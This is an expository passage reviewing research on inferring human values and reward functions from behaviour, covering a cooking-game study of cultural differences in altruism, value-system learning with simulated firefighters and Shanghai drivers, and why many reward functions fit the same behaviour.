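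One of these is fairness. The kitchen on the right is designed to be worse, and a participant might share to correct this without being especially generous. That participant would stop sharing if the kitchens were equal, whereas an altruist might continue. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the game involves fairness as well as altruism, and suggest that the learned rewards may capture fairness implicitly. The features can't distinguish the two motives, because none of them represents how hard each chef has to work.

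Participants may also have shared because the other chef asked. Andreoni and Rao (2010), in *The Power of Asking*, had participants divide $10 between themselves and another person, and varied which of the two could speak. People gave more whenever the recipient spoke. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, in *Avoiding The Ask*, studied charity collectors at the entrances to a supermarket. Donations increased greatly when collectors asked shoppers aloud to give, but between 26.2% and 32.6% of shoppers avoided a collector who asked. Someone who gives when asked may therefore prefer not to be asked. The economists think requests work mainly by arousing empathy, so giving on request can still be altruistic.

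In the cooking game, participants could not avoid the calls for help, and none of the 18 features records them. The learned reward therefore cannot represent a rule such as "help when someone asks". An agent following this reward would help a silent partner just as readily, although the participants might not have. The reward can't represent returning a favour either, since no feature records whether the partner has helped before, which the third round showed matters a great deal to people.

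Some participants may not have cared about their score, because the researchers paid a flat fee (two dollars on the main recruitment site) however many soups a participant delivered. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, tested the effect of real money on an online platform that Oliveira and colleagues also used for some recruitment. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, people gave away 43.8% on average when the points were worth nothing and 33.2% when they could earn up to a dollar. Money made little difference to how much people offered or contributed in three other games, but the cooking game resembles the dictator game in that the recipient cannot respond. Worthless points would make one group share more than the other only if the groups also differed in how much they cared about points. Oliveira and colleagues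 accept that not tying pay to score may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers expected. The philosopher María Jiménez-Buedo reviews this problem for simpler games in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026). Players in the dictator game give less when they can hide their choice, and they often take money when the rules allow it. Some researchers conclude that players give because of social pressure or a wish to be good experimental subjects, and others that players follow whatever norm seems to apply. The cooking game may well invite similar behaviour, since it has a special square for helping and a partner who keeps asking for help.

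People from different groups may also understand the same game differently. Jiménez-Buedo discusses a study in which the Machiguenga of Peru played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. The Machiguenga often offered as little as 20%, and the other player almost never refused. The anthropologist who ran the study found that they saw it as a fun game and attributed low offers to bad luck. Jiménez-Buedo argues that, without a clear account of what a game measures, researchers can conclude only that one population gives more than another in that game. Her argument seems to apply equally to the cooking game. Latino participants shared more in the first round, but this alone does not show that they valued the other chef's success more.

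### Differences between the groups besides culture

Women made up 77.9% of the White group and 51.8% of the Latino group. In a supplement to the paper, Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10% more than women in the first round, an effect twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. The cultural difference remained statistically significant when they controlled for gender, age and political orientation.

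Gender could still account for much of the gap. If the gender effect is twice the cultural effect, and is the same in both groups, then a difference of 26 percentage points in the share of women would produce between a third and a half of the raw gap in sharing. (The answer depends on whether "the cultural effect" means the gap before or after the adjustment.)

Adjusting for gender helps with the comparison between people but not between agents, because Oliveira and colleagues trained the agents on each group's traces without adjusting them. The "White" reward therefore comes mostly from women's play, and the "Latino" reward from a nearly even mix of women's and men's. The groups also differed politically: centrists made up 41.1% of the White participants and 20.9% of the Latino participants. Training the agents on samples matched for gender and politics would have allowed a better comparison,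 and the existing data might be large enough to do this.

The gender effect is also odd because men gave more in the cooking game, whereas women typically gave more in a large analysis of dictator games cited by Jiménez-Buedo. This suggests that the cooking game's measure of sharing also depends on something besides altruism, possibly familiarity with video games, since a skilled player can spare an onion more easily.

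The method learns one reward from a group's pooled traces, which also hides the differences between members, and that reward may not describe any of them. A group in which a few people share often and most never do can have the same average as one in which everyone shares occasionally.

### New kitchens

An agent that had only memorised movements would fail in a kitchen with a different layout, so Oliveira and colleagues applied the learned rewards to six new layouts without further training. They moved the chef, the onion store and the counters. Helping took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, about as many in one and more in two.

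The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three where helping was quicker. The learned rewards can be used in kitchens that were not in the training data, as long as the same features describe them. But all six results come from the same two reward functions, so they are not six independent confirmations of a cultural difference.

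The sharing ratio is also a doubtful measure when distances change, because it averages the reward over the steps of a trip. An eight-step trip scores the same as a four-step trip if the reward per step is the same, but a person deciding whether to help would probably care about the extra time.

The agents' ratios are an untested forecast of how people would behave in the new kitchens. To test it, the researchers would also have needed people to play in those kitchens. White and Latino participants might both stop sharing if the bridge were far away, or only one group might.

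### From onions to money

The more ambitious test uses a different task called "keep or donate", which the team added after the 2023 version of the paper. One agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have to pay expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps there is a payday, when the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other only 2. At every step, the first agent chooses whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit.

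These rules make the choice hard. On average, the first agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has almost nothing to spare. The other agent earns 0.25 and also spends 1.2, so it soon runs out of money without help.

To connect this task to the cooking game, the researchers replaced two features with more general ones. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the values the agents had learned for the original features. "I have the resource" is worth 1 to every agent. "Other agent has the resource" is worth 0 to the selfish agent, 0.08 to the White-trained agent, 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 1 to the fully altruistic agent. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 whenever the first agent's balance falls to zero.

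A step without money therefore leaves the first agent 2 points worse off, because it misses the 1 point it would have earned and takes a penalty of 1. Ignoring later effects, the Latino-trained agent would accept a risk of up to 13.5% of one such step so that the other agent has money for one step, while the White-trained agent would accept a risk of only up to 4%.

As expected from these weights, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained agent over 100 simulated episodes. The result held when the researchers doubled the length of the episodes or changed the chance of a large expense. The agents also tended to donate when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. This apparent consideration follows from how the researchers set up the reward. The reward depends only on whether each agent has any money, so donating to an agent that already has some brings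 no immediate reward.

Once the weights were set, the outcome was almost inevitable, because the agents differ only in how much they value the other agent having money, and those that value it more give more. The experiment adds the translation from onions to money, which Oliveira and colleagues made themselves. They acknowledge this and warn that features chosen by hand can introduce bias.

The choice of features is also questionable. An onion in the pot is partway to becoming points, so it is not much like money someone already has. One of the 18 features, "agent has onion", seems a more natural match for "I have the resource", and using it might have produced different weights. The weights are also relative, so a group that cared less about making soup would have a higher ratio than another group, even if both cared equally about the other chef. In the money task, this would appear as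 generosity.

### Whether the reward transfers better than copied actions

Oliveira and colleagues accept that behavioural cloning, a simpler method, could also produce an agent that behaves like the average member of a group. But they argue that a reward attached to features, unlike copied actions, can apply wherever those features recur, perhaps in a more abstract form. For example, a policy that has learned to turn towards the bridge is no use in a task without a bridge.

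This is a good argument for learning rewards, and the money task illustrates it. But the task uses only one number from each group's reward function, the value of the other agent's resource relative to one's own. A researcher could have estimated such a number without a neural network, by counting how often each group shared and applying the Boltzmann rule. Oliveira and colleagues did not compare their method with this simpler one. They did not test a copying method in the new kitchens either, though a policy given the same 18 numbers might also have worked there.

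The reply is stronger about checking what a machine has learned. A designer can see that the agent gives the other chef's onion a weight of 0.27 and ask whether that is acceptable. Oliveira and colleagues present this as an advantage over large neural networks, whose behaviour is harder to analyse. They also recognise that it depends on features that people can understand, and that people might not understand features learned automatically.

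The team's claims vary in strength. In the 2023 version, they described the agents as acquiring a "value system" and a community's moral codes, while in the published paper they refer more cautiously to culturally typical behaviours and values. Meltzoff told Joseph that the work was only an initial "proof of concept". In the University of Washington's press release, the senior researcher, Rajesh Rao, said the approach would scale with more data and more varied data, and that a company could use it to adapt a model to a culture before releasing it there. The experiment provides little evidence on this because it covers two groups and one kind of helping, with a single clear way to help. Oliveira and colleagues say they do not know how much data or which new features a more realistic setting would need.

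They do propose testing their result directly by having Latino and White participants play the donation game. If people's choices did not match the agents', they write, the agents would be culturally misaligned. As a reason to think this could happen, they cite a study by the anthropologist Lee Cronk, in which Maasai men in East Africa behaved differently in a standard trust game when he presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A reward learned from the standard version could have mispredicted the same men's choices in the gift-giving version.

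## Recovering known values from simulated firefighters and drivers

When the demonstrators are programs, researchers can check the learned rewards against the demonstrators' own values, which nobody could do for the participants in the cooking game. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and three colleagues at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid made this check with simulated firefighters and drivers in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

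They call the problem value system learning and divide it into two tasks. The learner first works out a value grounding, a rule that specifies how well each action in each situation fits each value, such as how professional it is. The learner assumes that everyone shares this grounding. It then infers each agent's value weights from its behaviour, because agents who share a grounding may still disagree about how much professionalism matters compared with other values. The values here are named from the start, whereas in the cooking game the researchers learned weights for onions and interpreted them as altruism afterwards.

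### Two routes and two values

The team illustrates the idea with a car trip. One route is short but goes through a congested city centre. The other follows a highway and takes slightly longer, but uses much less fuel. The scores are negative because they represent costs.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
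| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient, because the highway saves a lot of fuel and takes only slightly longer.

Now suppose an observer knows the scores and sees the driver take the highway, but doesn't know the weights. Call them w_e for efficiency and w_s for sustainability. The highway has the higher total whenever

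0.8 w_s > 0.3 w_e

so the choice reveals only that efficiency counts for less than 8/3 as much as sustainability. Weights of 2 and 1 satisfy this condition, but so do equal weights, and so does a complete lack of interest in saving time. Further choices can narrow the range. If the same driver refuses a detour that would save 0.8 in fuel at a cost of 0.5 in time, efficiency must count for more than 8/5 as much as sustainability. The ratio then lies between 1.6 and about 2.67. Watching the driver make the original choice a hundred more times would not narrow it at all.

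The team warns that the weights also depend on the units of the scores. If someone measured time in units half as large, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and weights of 2 and 1 would favour the city centre. A claim that efficiency matters twice as much therefore has no definite meaning without the grounding.

### Learning what each value means

The team could also have used IRL for the grounding, by observing agents who care about only one value. They decided against it because such behaviour shows only which option is best. If an agent devoted to sustainability always picks action a over b and c, its choices give no evidence about whether b is more sustainable than c. That comparison matters when another agent has to balance sustainability against something else, because it may have good reason to choose between b and c.

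They use graded comparisons instead. Each comparison gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how much better one trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, is than another on a single value. The Bradley-Terry formula produces y, which here measures the size of the difference rather than the chance that someone prefers one option. On efficiency, the city route scores 0.57 against the highway. On sustainability, the highway scores 0.69 against the city route. Computing ln(y / (1 − y)) recovers the original differences, 0.3 and 0.8. For each value, a neural network learns to score individual actions so that the totals over whole trajectories reproduce the grades.

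Simple rankings of the options on each value would not be enough, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) show with a small example in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. An agent prefers option 1 to option 2, and option 2 to option 3. Option 1 is the best on the first value and the worst on the second, option 2 is the reverse, and option 3 is in between on both. If the scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain the agent's preferences. If the scores are instead (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.7), the rankings on each value are the same, but no weights can explain the preferences, because preferring option 1 to option 2 requires the first value to count for more than the second, and preferring option 2 to option 3 requires it to count for less.

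With exact grades, the team proves three results about the grounding:

- If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, and the network fits the grades perfectly, then its totals for a value differ from the true ones by the same constant for every trajectory in the data.
- Adding a constant to each value's totals, or multiplying the totals for all the values by one positive number, leaves every agent's preferences the same.
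- If the true score is a weighted sum of p known features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough to recover it exactly.

The first result covers only trajectories in the data. The third also covers new trajectories, but in practice nobody knows whether the true score has this simple form or which trajectories to choose.

For the second task, the team uses the neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL described earlier. Almost everything in the network is already fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the value scores, so the learner only has to find one weight per value. The fitting loop is the same, except that it compares how often each action is taken in each situation, not just how often each situation occurs.

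### Firefighters

Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) designed the firefighting scenario to train real firefighters, and describe it in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*. They consulted members of the Catalan Fire Brigade and chose two values that often conflict. Professionalism means following the brigade's rules and procedures, which put firefighters' safety ahead of high-risk tactics. Proximity means responding quickly to the community's needs, and it can justify a rescue in poor conditions.

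A single firefighter faces a burning apartment building with up to four people in the area to be evacuated. The state records the intensity of the fire, the number of people left, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health. This gives 400 possible states. There are five actions:

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
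| Evacuate occupants | up to +1, less in a fiercer fire | +1 |
| Contain the fire | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | +0.6, or +0.3 without equipment ready | +0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | +1 | −0.5 |

Pointless actions, such as preparing equipment that is already ready, score −1 on both values. In the 2026 experiment, any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated also scores −1 on both.

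These scores determine how the weights affect behaviour. Suppose the equipment is ready, professionalism has weight w and proximity has weight 1 − w. Containing the fire then scores 0.2 + 0.6w, and aggressive suppression scores 0.5 + 0.1w. Based on the immediate scores alone, containment is better if w is above 0.6. A firefighter also has to consider what happens next, so the actual threshold may be different.

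The team simulated six firefighters, whose weight on professionalism ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each was Boltzmann-rational and planned over 50 actions. To learn the grounding, the team generated 10,000 graded comparisons for each value, using trajectories with many random actions so that the data included both good and poor conduct. When tested on 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, the learned grounding gave the correct preference for 98.7% to 99.5% of them, depending on the weights.

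The learner did even better on the second task. It recovered every firefighter's weights to three decimal places with the true grounding and to within 0.002 with the learned grounding, where (0.4, 0.6) came back as (0.401, 0.601). The learned values also reproduced the firefighters' behaviour and predicted more than 99% of each firefighter's preferences between random trajectories, including ones no sensible firefighter would follow.

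The firefighters' randomness probably helped. If a driver always takes the better of the two routes, an observer learns only that the ratio of the weights is below 8/3. A Boltzmann-rational driver with weights of 2 and 1 would take the highway about 55% of the time, and from that percentage the observer can calculate that the totals differ by 0.2, which gives an equation for the weights instead of an inequality. This works only if the observer knows how random the driver is, and the team gave the firefighters the same choice rule that the learner assumes.

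The learner also had an unusual advantage because the team gave it each firefighter's complete policy, with the exact probability of every action, rather than a sample of recorded incidents. This matters because the firefighters behaved quite similarly. The one who cared only about proximity averaged 4.26 on professionalism, and the one who cared only about professionalism averaged 4.89. Averages over 1,000 simulated incidents varied by about 0.03 to 0.06 from one repetition to the next. From these averages alone, a learner with 1,000 recorded incidents could get a weight wrong by 0.05 or more. It could do better by counting individual actions, but an accuracy of 0.002 seems unlikely.

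The experiment also can't show whether the scores capture what firefighters mean by professionalism. Osman and colleagues intended an evacuation to count as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the situation. The formula in the 2026 paper instead subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter's knowledge is good. This may be only a misprint, but a recovery test would not detect such a mistake because it treats the researchers' scores as correct.

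### Drivers

The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers care about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (short travel time). A segment's score on each value is its length multiplied by a fixed number for its type of road. The team simulated ten drivers who weighted the three values differently, and each always took the route with the highest weighted total.

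Learning the grounding was easy, because the network received the fuel, comfort and time costs as inputs and only had to match each value to the right cost. The learned grounding gave the correct preference for every test pair. The learner then matched each driver's behaviour exactly in all ten repetitions, meaning that from any starting point it would take the same route or an equally good one.

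The weights were less accurate. The table shows half of the drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |
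| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the learner gives it a weight of about 0.15, mostly by giving efficiency too little. The team attributes this to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. A driver who saves time usually saves fuel too, so the learner cannot determine which of them the driver wanted.

The drivers' average scores support this explanation. The driver who cared only about sustainability used about 2% less fuel than the one who cared only about efficiency, and took about 1% longer. Comfort is easier to identify because it conflicts with the other two values. The driver who cared only about comfort used about 20% more fuel than the one who cared only about sustainability.

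The first and last drivers in the table are an even clearer example. The first gives sustainability no weight and the last gives all three values equal weight, yet their average scores differ by no more than 0.002 on any value, so they must have driven almost the same routes. The learner recovered the last driver's weights almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that it can identify equal weights, because the first driver's very similar behaviour led to quite different estimates.

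The correlation would have mattered less if the drivers had been Boltzmann-rational like the firefighters, because how often a driver took a slightly worse route would then have been evidence about the weights. These drivers always took the best route, so all the weights that produce the same routes fit their behaviour equally well. The experiment doesn't show how much of the error is due to the correlation and how much to the drivers always taking the best route, since the team did not test Boltzmann-rational drivers on the same roads.

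The wrong weights have little effect as long as the roads stay the same. But suppose a new road offers the first driver an equally comfortable detour that saves four units of fuel for every extra unit of time. The driver would refuse, because it places no value on saving fuel. A machine with the recovered weights would accept, as it would any equally comfortable detour that saved more than about three units of fuel per extra unit of time. The 95% accuracy is already a sign of this problem, because the learner copies the driver perfectly but gets some preferences wrong when the comparison includes routes the driver would never take.

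### Applying the method to people

Everyone in these simulations means the same thing by each value. The team considers this reasonable in fields such as medicine, where professionals largely agree on terms like "autonomy", but not in multicultural societies. "Fairness", for example, can mean balanced give-and-take to one person and an equal division of work to another. Osman and colleagues also report that many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, so a firefighter there might regard a dangerous rescue as thoroughly professional. A learner using the Catalan scores would infer that this firefighter cared little about professionalism.

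People also can't supply the exact grades that the team calculated from the true rewards. The team suggests asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and converting the ratings into grades with the same formula. But the second proof above allows the learned scores to be stretched only if the scores for every value are stretched equally. If people spread their ratings for professionalism twice as widely as they should, relative to proximity, the learner would underestimate the weight of professionalism even with perfect data on behaviour. Thousands of comparisons per value would also be a lot to ask of experts. The team plans to reduce the number, possibly by having the learner choose which questions to ask.

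No one would have a person's complete policy either. The method can use recorded behaviour to estimate how often a person takes each action, and the team expects such records to be fairly easy to collect. But Osman and colleagues describe behavioural data in firefighting as often scarce or difficult to collect, which is why they asked experts to define the scores.

In the 2025 study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the assumption that people add up values with fixed weights on data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes. The researchers assumed that the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort, and defined each value themselves. They used simple preferences rather than graded ones and learned the grounding and the weights together. One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three groups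 with separate weights matched 84.5%. When the researchers learned the grounding first and then the weights, as in the firefighter and driver experiments, a single set of weights matched only 75.0%. A neural network that did not use the named values matched 96.4%. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. These figures appear to measure fit to the training data, so part of the network's advantage could be overfitting.

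The single set of weights put 99% on comfort, which is hard to believe of 388 travellers. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where neither route was better on both counts, they let the learner decide which was more comfortable. They suspect that it did so in a way that fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever the travellers preferred, and its weight is weak evidence of how much they valued comfort.

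The three groups are more believable. About 262 travellers mainly valued comfort, 88 valued time and 38 valued cost. The learner had no data on why people were travelling, but 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. This is some independent evidence that the weights reflect a real difference. But that difference may be in circumstances rather than values, because someone whose employer buys the ticket has less reason to care about its price.

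The simulated agents also act only on the listed values, except when breaking ties. The team acknowledges that people have other needs and goals. If a driver takes the highway because a friend lives near it, the learner will attribute the choice to sustainability, efficiency or comfort, the only values in the model.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for exact grades by asking each simulated agent which of two trajectories it prefers overall and which is better on each value. The learner builds a shared grounding, sorts the agents into groups with similar weights, and collects further comparisons of trajectories that its own policies produce. In the firefighter scenario, with 15 agents and five sets of weights, it correctly predicted an average of 96.8% of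 each agent's preferences in a separate test set. In some cases, however, it learned two sets of weights that expressed different preferences but led to the same policy, so an observer could tell them apart by asking about preferences but not by watching an agent follow that policy.

The researchers also want to let the weights depend on context. A driver might usually favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in a densely populated area. They prefer this to combining the values with a neural network, which could represent more complicated preferences but would be much harder to interpret. Context-dependent weights would make the model more realistic, but the learner would have to infer a separate set for each context from less behaviour. It would still be unable to determine whether a driver cared about speed or saving fuel in a district where the fastest roads also use the least fuel.

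## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The learner got the Shanghai drivers' weights wrong partly because saving time on those roads usually saved fuel as well. On different roads, saving time might not have saved fuel. But in any single environment, even with unlimited data and a demonstrator who never errs, many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Researchers call this more general problem a failure of identifiability.

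### From the zero reward to potential shaping

In the extreme case, which Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000, every situation and action earns zero reward. Every policy then also earns zero, so whatever the demonstrator does is optimal. Cao and colleagues note that any constant reward has the same effect.

Assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational rules out the zero reward, because with zero reward they would choose every action equally often. But it still allows a trivial solution, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. Ana shares her lunch 80% of the time, so sharing gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, and not sharing gets ln 0.2, or −1.61. The difference is ln 4, as before, and the fit is perfect. This reward only restates the policy on a log scale, and Rawat and Rust (2026) use it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that a perfect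 fit need not recover the true reward.

Potential shaping generates many more alternatives. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, as a way to give a learning machine extra hints without changing what it should do. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, add to its reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way. The total reward for every course of action from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

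### Helping or ignoring

Suppose Ana passes a man who has fallen in an empty street. If she helps, she gets a reward of 1 and the situation moves to state H, where he is back on his feet. If she ignores him, she gets 0 and the situation moves to state I, where he is still on the ground. Both states are permanent and give no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The total reward is 1 for helping and 0 for ignoring him, so a Boltzmann-rational Ana helps 73% of the time.

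Now shape this reward with a potential of 10 on I and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring the man pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each later step in I pays 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With discounting, this endless series of losses comes to −0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = −9, so ignoring him is still worth 0 in total. Helping is still worth 1, and Ana still helps 73% of the time. (This works only because time keeps passing in I. If everything stopped there, nothing would offset the 9.)

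On a busy street, somebody else will help the man if Ana doesn't, so both actions lead to H. Under her true reward, helping is still worth 1 and ignoring is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, ignoring is worth 9, and the later losses don't occur because nobody enters I. A machine that maximised the shaped reward would therefore walk past the man. The same happens with any potential on I above about 1.11, even though all of these rewards fit Ana's behaviour in the empty street perfectly.

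A third reward also fits. It gives nothing for either action and 0.11 for every step the man spends on his feet. Shaping produces this reward with a potential of −1.11 on H. Under it, Ana cares about the man's recovery but not about who helps him, so she is indifferent in the busy street.

| Reward function | Helping | Ignoring | Each step in H | Each step in I | Helps in empty street | Helps in busy street |
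|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Shaped reward | 1 | 9 | 0 | −1 | 73% | 0.03% |
| Outcome reward | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 73% | 50% |

These reward functions depend only on the state and the action. Ng, Harada and Russell's formula also depends on the next state, and in that form shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. Under their formula, a person who ignored the man and still arrived in H would receive 0 instead of 9. This doesn't help the learner much, though, because nobody in the empty street ever ignores the man and arrives in H. The learner has no evidence about the reward for doing so and could assign it any number.

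### What behaviour determines

Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves open when the learner knows the environment and the discount factor. Choose any long-run value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. (The formula fixes the demonstrator's level of randomness at 1.) Kang credits two economists, Magnac and Thesmar, with establishing essentially the same result in 2002.

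The learner is therefore missing one number per state. In the firefighting scenario, 400 states and five actions give 2,000 unknown rewards. A firefighter's complete policy gives only 1,600 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to 1. This leaves 400 degrees of freedom in the rewards. The firefighters' weights were unaffected only because the scores for each value were already fixed.

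*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to rewards that depend on the next state. It proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines such a reward only up to potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose Ana's help succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for trying leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for succeeding, so an observer can't tell whether she values the attempt or the success. The two rewards would predict different behaviour if her chances of success changed.

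A demonstrator who always takes the best action, as the Shanghai drivers did, reveals even less, because the same behaviour fits whether helping is worth 1 or 1,000. These limits apply even with unlimited data and a demonstrator who chooses exactly as the learner assumes. Mistakes by the demonstrator make the inference harder still.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the purpose at hand. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that comparing policies meets this condition as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator then gives the same difference in value between any two policies, including ones nobody has demonstrated. In the empty street, for example,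 all three rewards in the table make always helping worth 1 more than always ignoring. A machine could use any of them to work out that it should help every time, and so do better than Ana by her own standard.

This may be why IRL works well in some large applications. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The system recommends routes on much the same roads that drivers used in those trips, so it may not need to identify the true reward.

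The proof does not cover changing the environment, changing the discount factor or interpreting the reward itself. The last matters most for learning values, because a designer who inspected the shaped reward would see 9 for ignoring the man and 1 for helping him, and might conclude that Ana is callous.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that wherever the effects of actions differ between the old environment and a new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value in the new one. The result depends on allowing rewards that vary with the next state, and it doesn't predict what a particular algorithm will produce. Rawat and Rust are somewhat more optimistic, citing work in economics which shows that some predictions about changed conditions are the same under every reward that fits. A researcher may therefore be able to check a particular prediction without finding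 the true reward.

### Observing the demonstrator elsewhere

The most direct remedy is to observe the same person in another environment. In the busy street, both of Ana's actions lead to H, so her choice depends only on the rewards for the actions themselves. If she still helps 73% of the time, the observer can reject both the shaped reward and the outcome reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the whole reward function, up to an added constant, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the environments differ enough. Observing the demonstrator with two different discount factors can also work. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not enough when shaping the true reward with some potential in each can give the same new reward, because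 the behaviour in both environments then also fits the new reward.

The two streets are an example of this failure. Subtracting 5 from the reward for both helping and ignoring doesn't change Ana's behaviour in either street, so the observer can't tell whether she would rather not have met the man. To find out, the observer would need a third environment in which she could see him from a distance and choose another route, as some supermarket shoppers did to avoid the charity collectors.

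Environments that differ only slightly are not much use in practice for telling rewards apart. Suppose the second street is almost empty, so that somebody else helps only 1% of the time when Ana doesn't. The true reward predicts that she helps on 73.1% of occasions, and the shaped reward predicts 71.3%. Distinguishing these reliably would take more than 2,000 observations, whereas a handful would be enough in the busy street. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in estimating a policy can become large errors in the reward.

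In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed letting the learner choose the environments. They distinguished ambiguity that comes only from how a reward is written down, which they considered superficial, from ambiguity that a better experiment could remove. In their most favourable setting, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size and the required precision. They tested a more realistic algorithm that picks each new environment to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. In a simple maze, this algorithm did much better than methods that use a single environment.

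This remedy assumes that someone can arrange the environments, which is harder when they involve people in need of help than when they are mazes. It also assumes that the person's reward is the same in each one. The Maasai men played a trust game differently when the anthropologist related it to a local tradition, which is a reason to doubt this second assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers observing several people instead, each in a different environment or with a different discount factor. They must all share one reward function, which seems a strong assumption about people's values.

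Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the demonstrator is cooperative. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that cooperative IRL with a single task leaves this ambiguity, and it proposes learning from several tasks.

Pairwise preferences can provide some of the missing information without a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen in an environment. The comparisons must include single steps and the option of nothing happening. For example, Ana could compare one step in state I with nothing. Under her true reward both have a reward of 0, so she would choose each half the time. Under the shaped reward a step in I has a reward of −1, so she would choose nothing 73% of the time. But the method relies on her judging only the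 step itself, and a person asked about a man lying in the street would probably also think about what happens to him next.

### Assumptions that select one reward

If nobody can collect further evidence, the researcher has to choose between the rewards that fit by making an assumption about them.

One option is to assume that rewards depend only on states, not on actions. The rewards learned from the cooking game had this form, and adversarial IRL's guarantee of recovering the reward requires it. Kang gives the condition under which this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. Actions must lead to states different enough that shaping the reward with any non-constant potential would make it depend on the action.

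In Ana's case, this assumption rules out both the shaped reward and her true reward, which is higher for helping than for ignoring in the same state. The learner would infer the outcome reward and wrongly predict that she is indifferent in the busy street. Philosophers disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome. Using a reward that depends only on states assumes that it does, unless the states also record what the agent has done.

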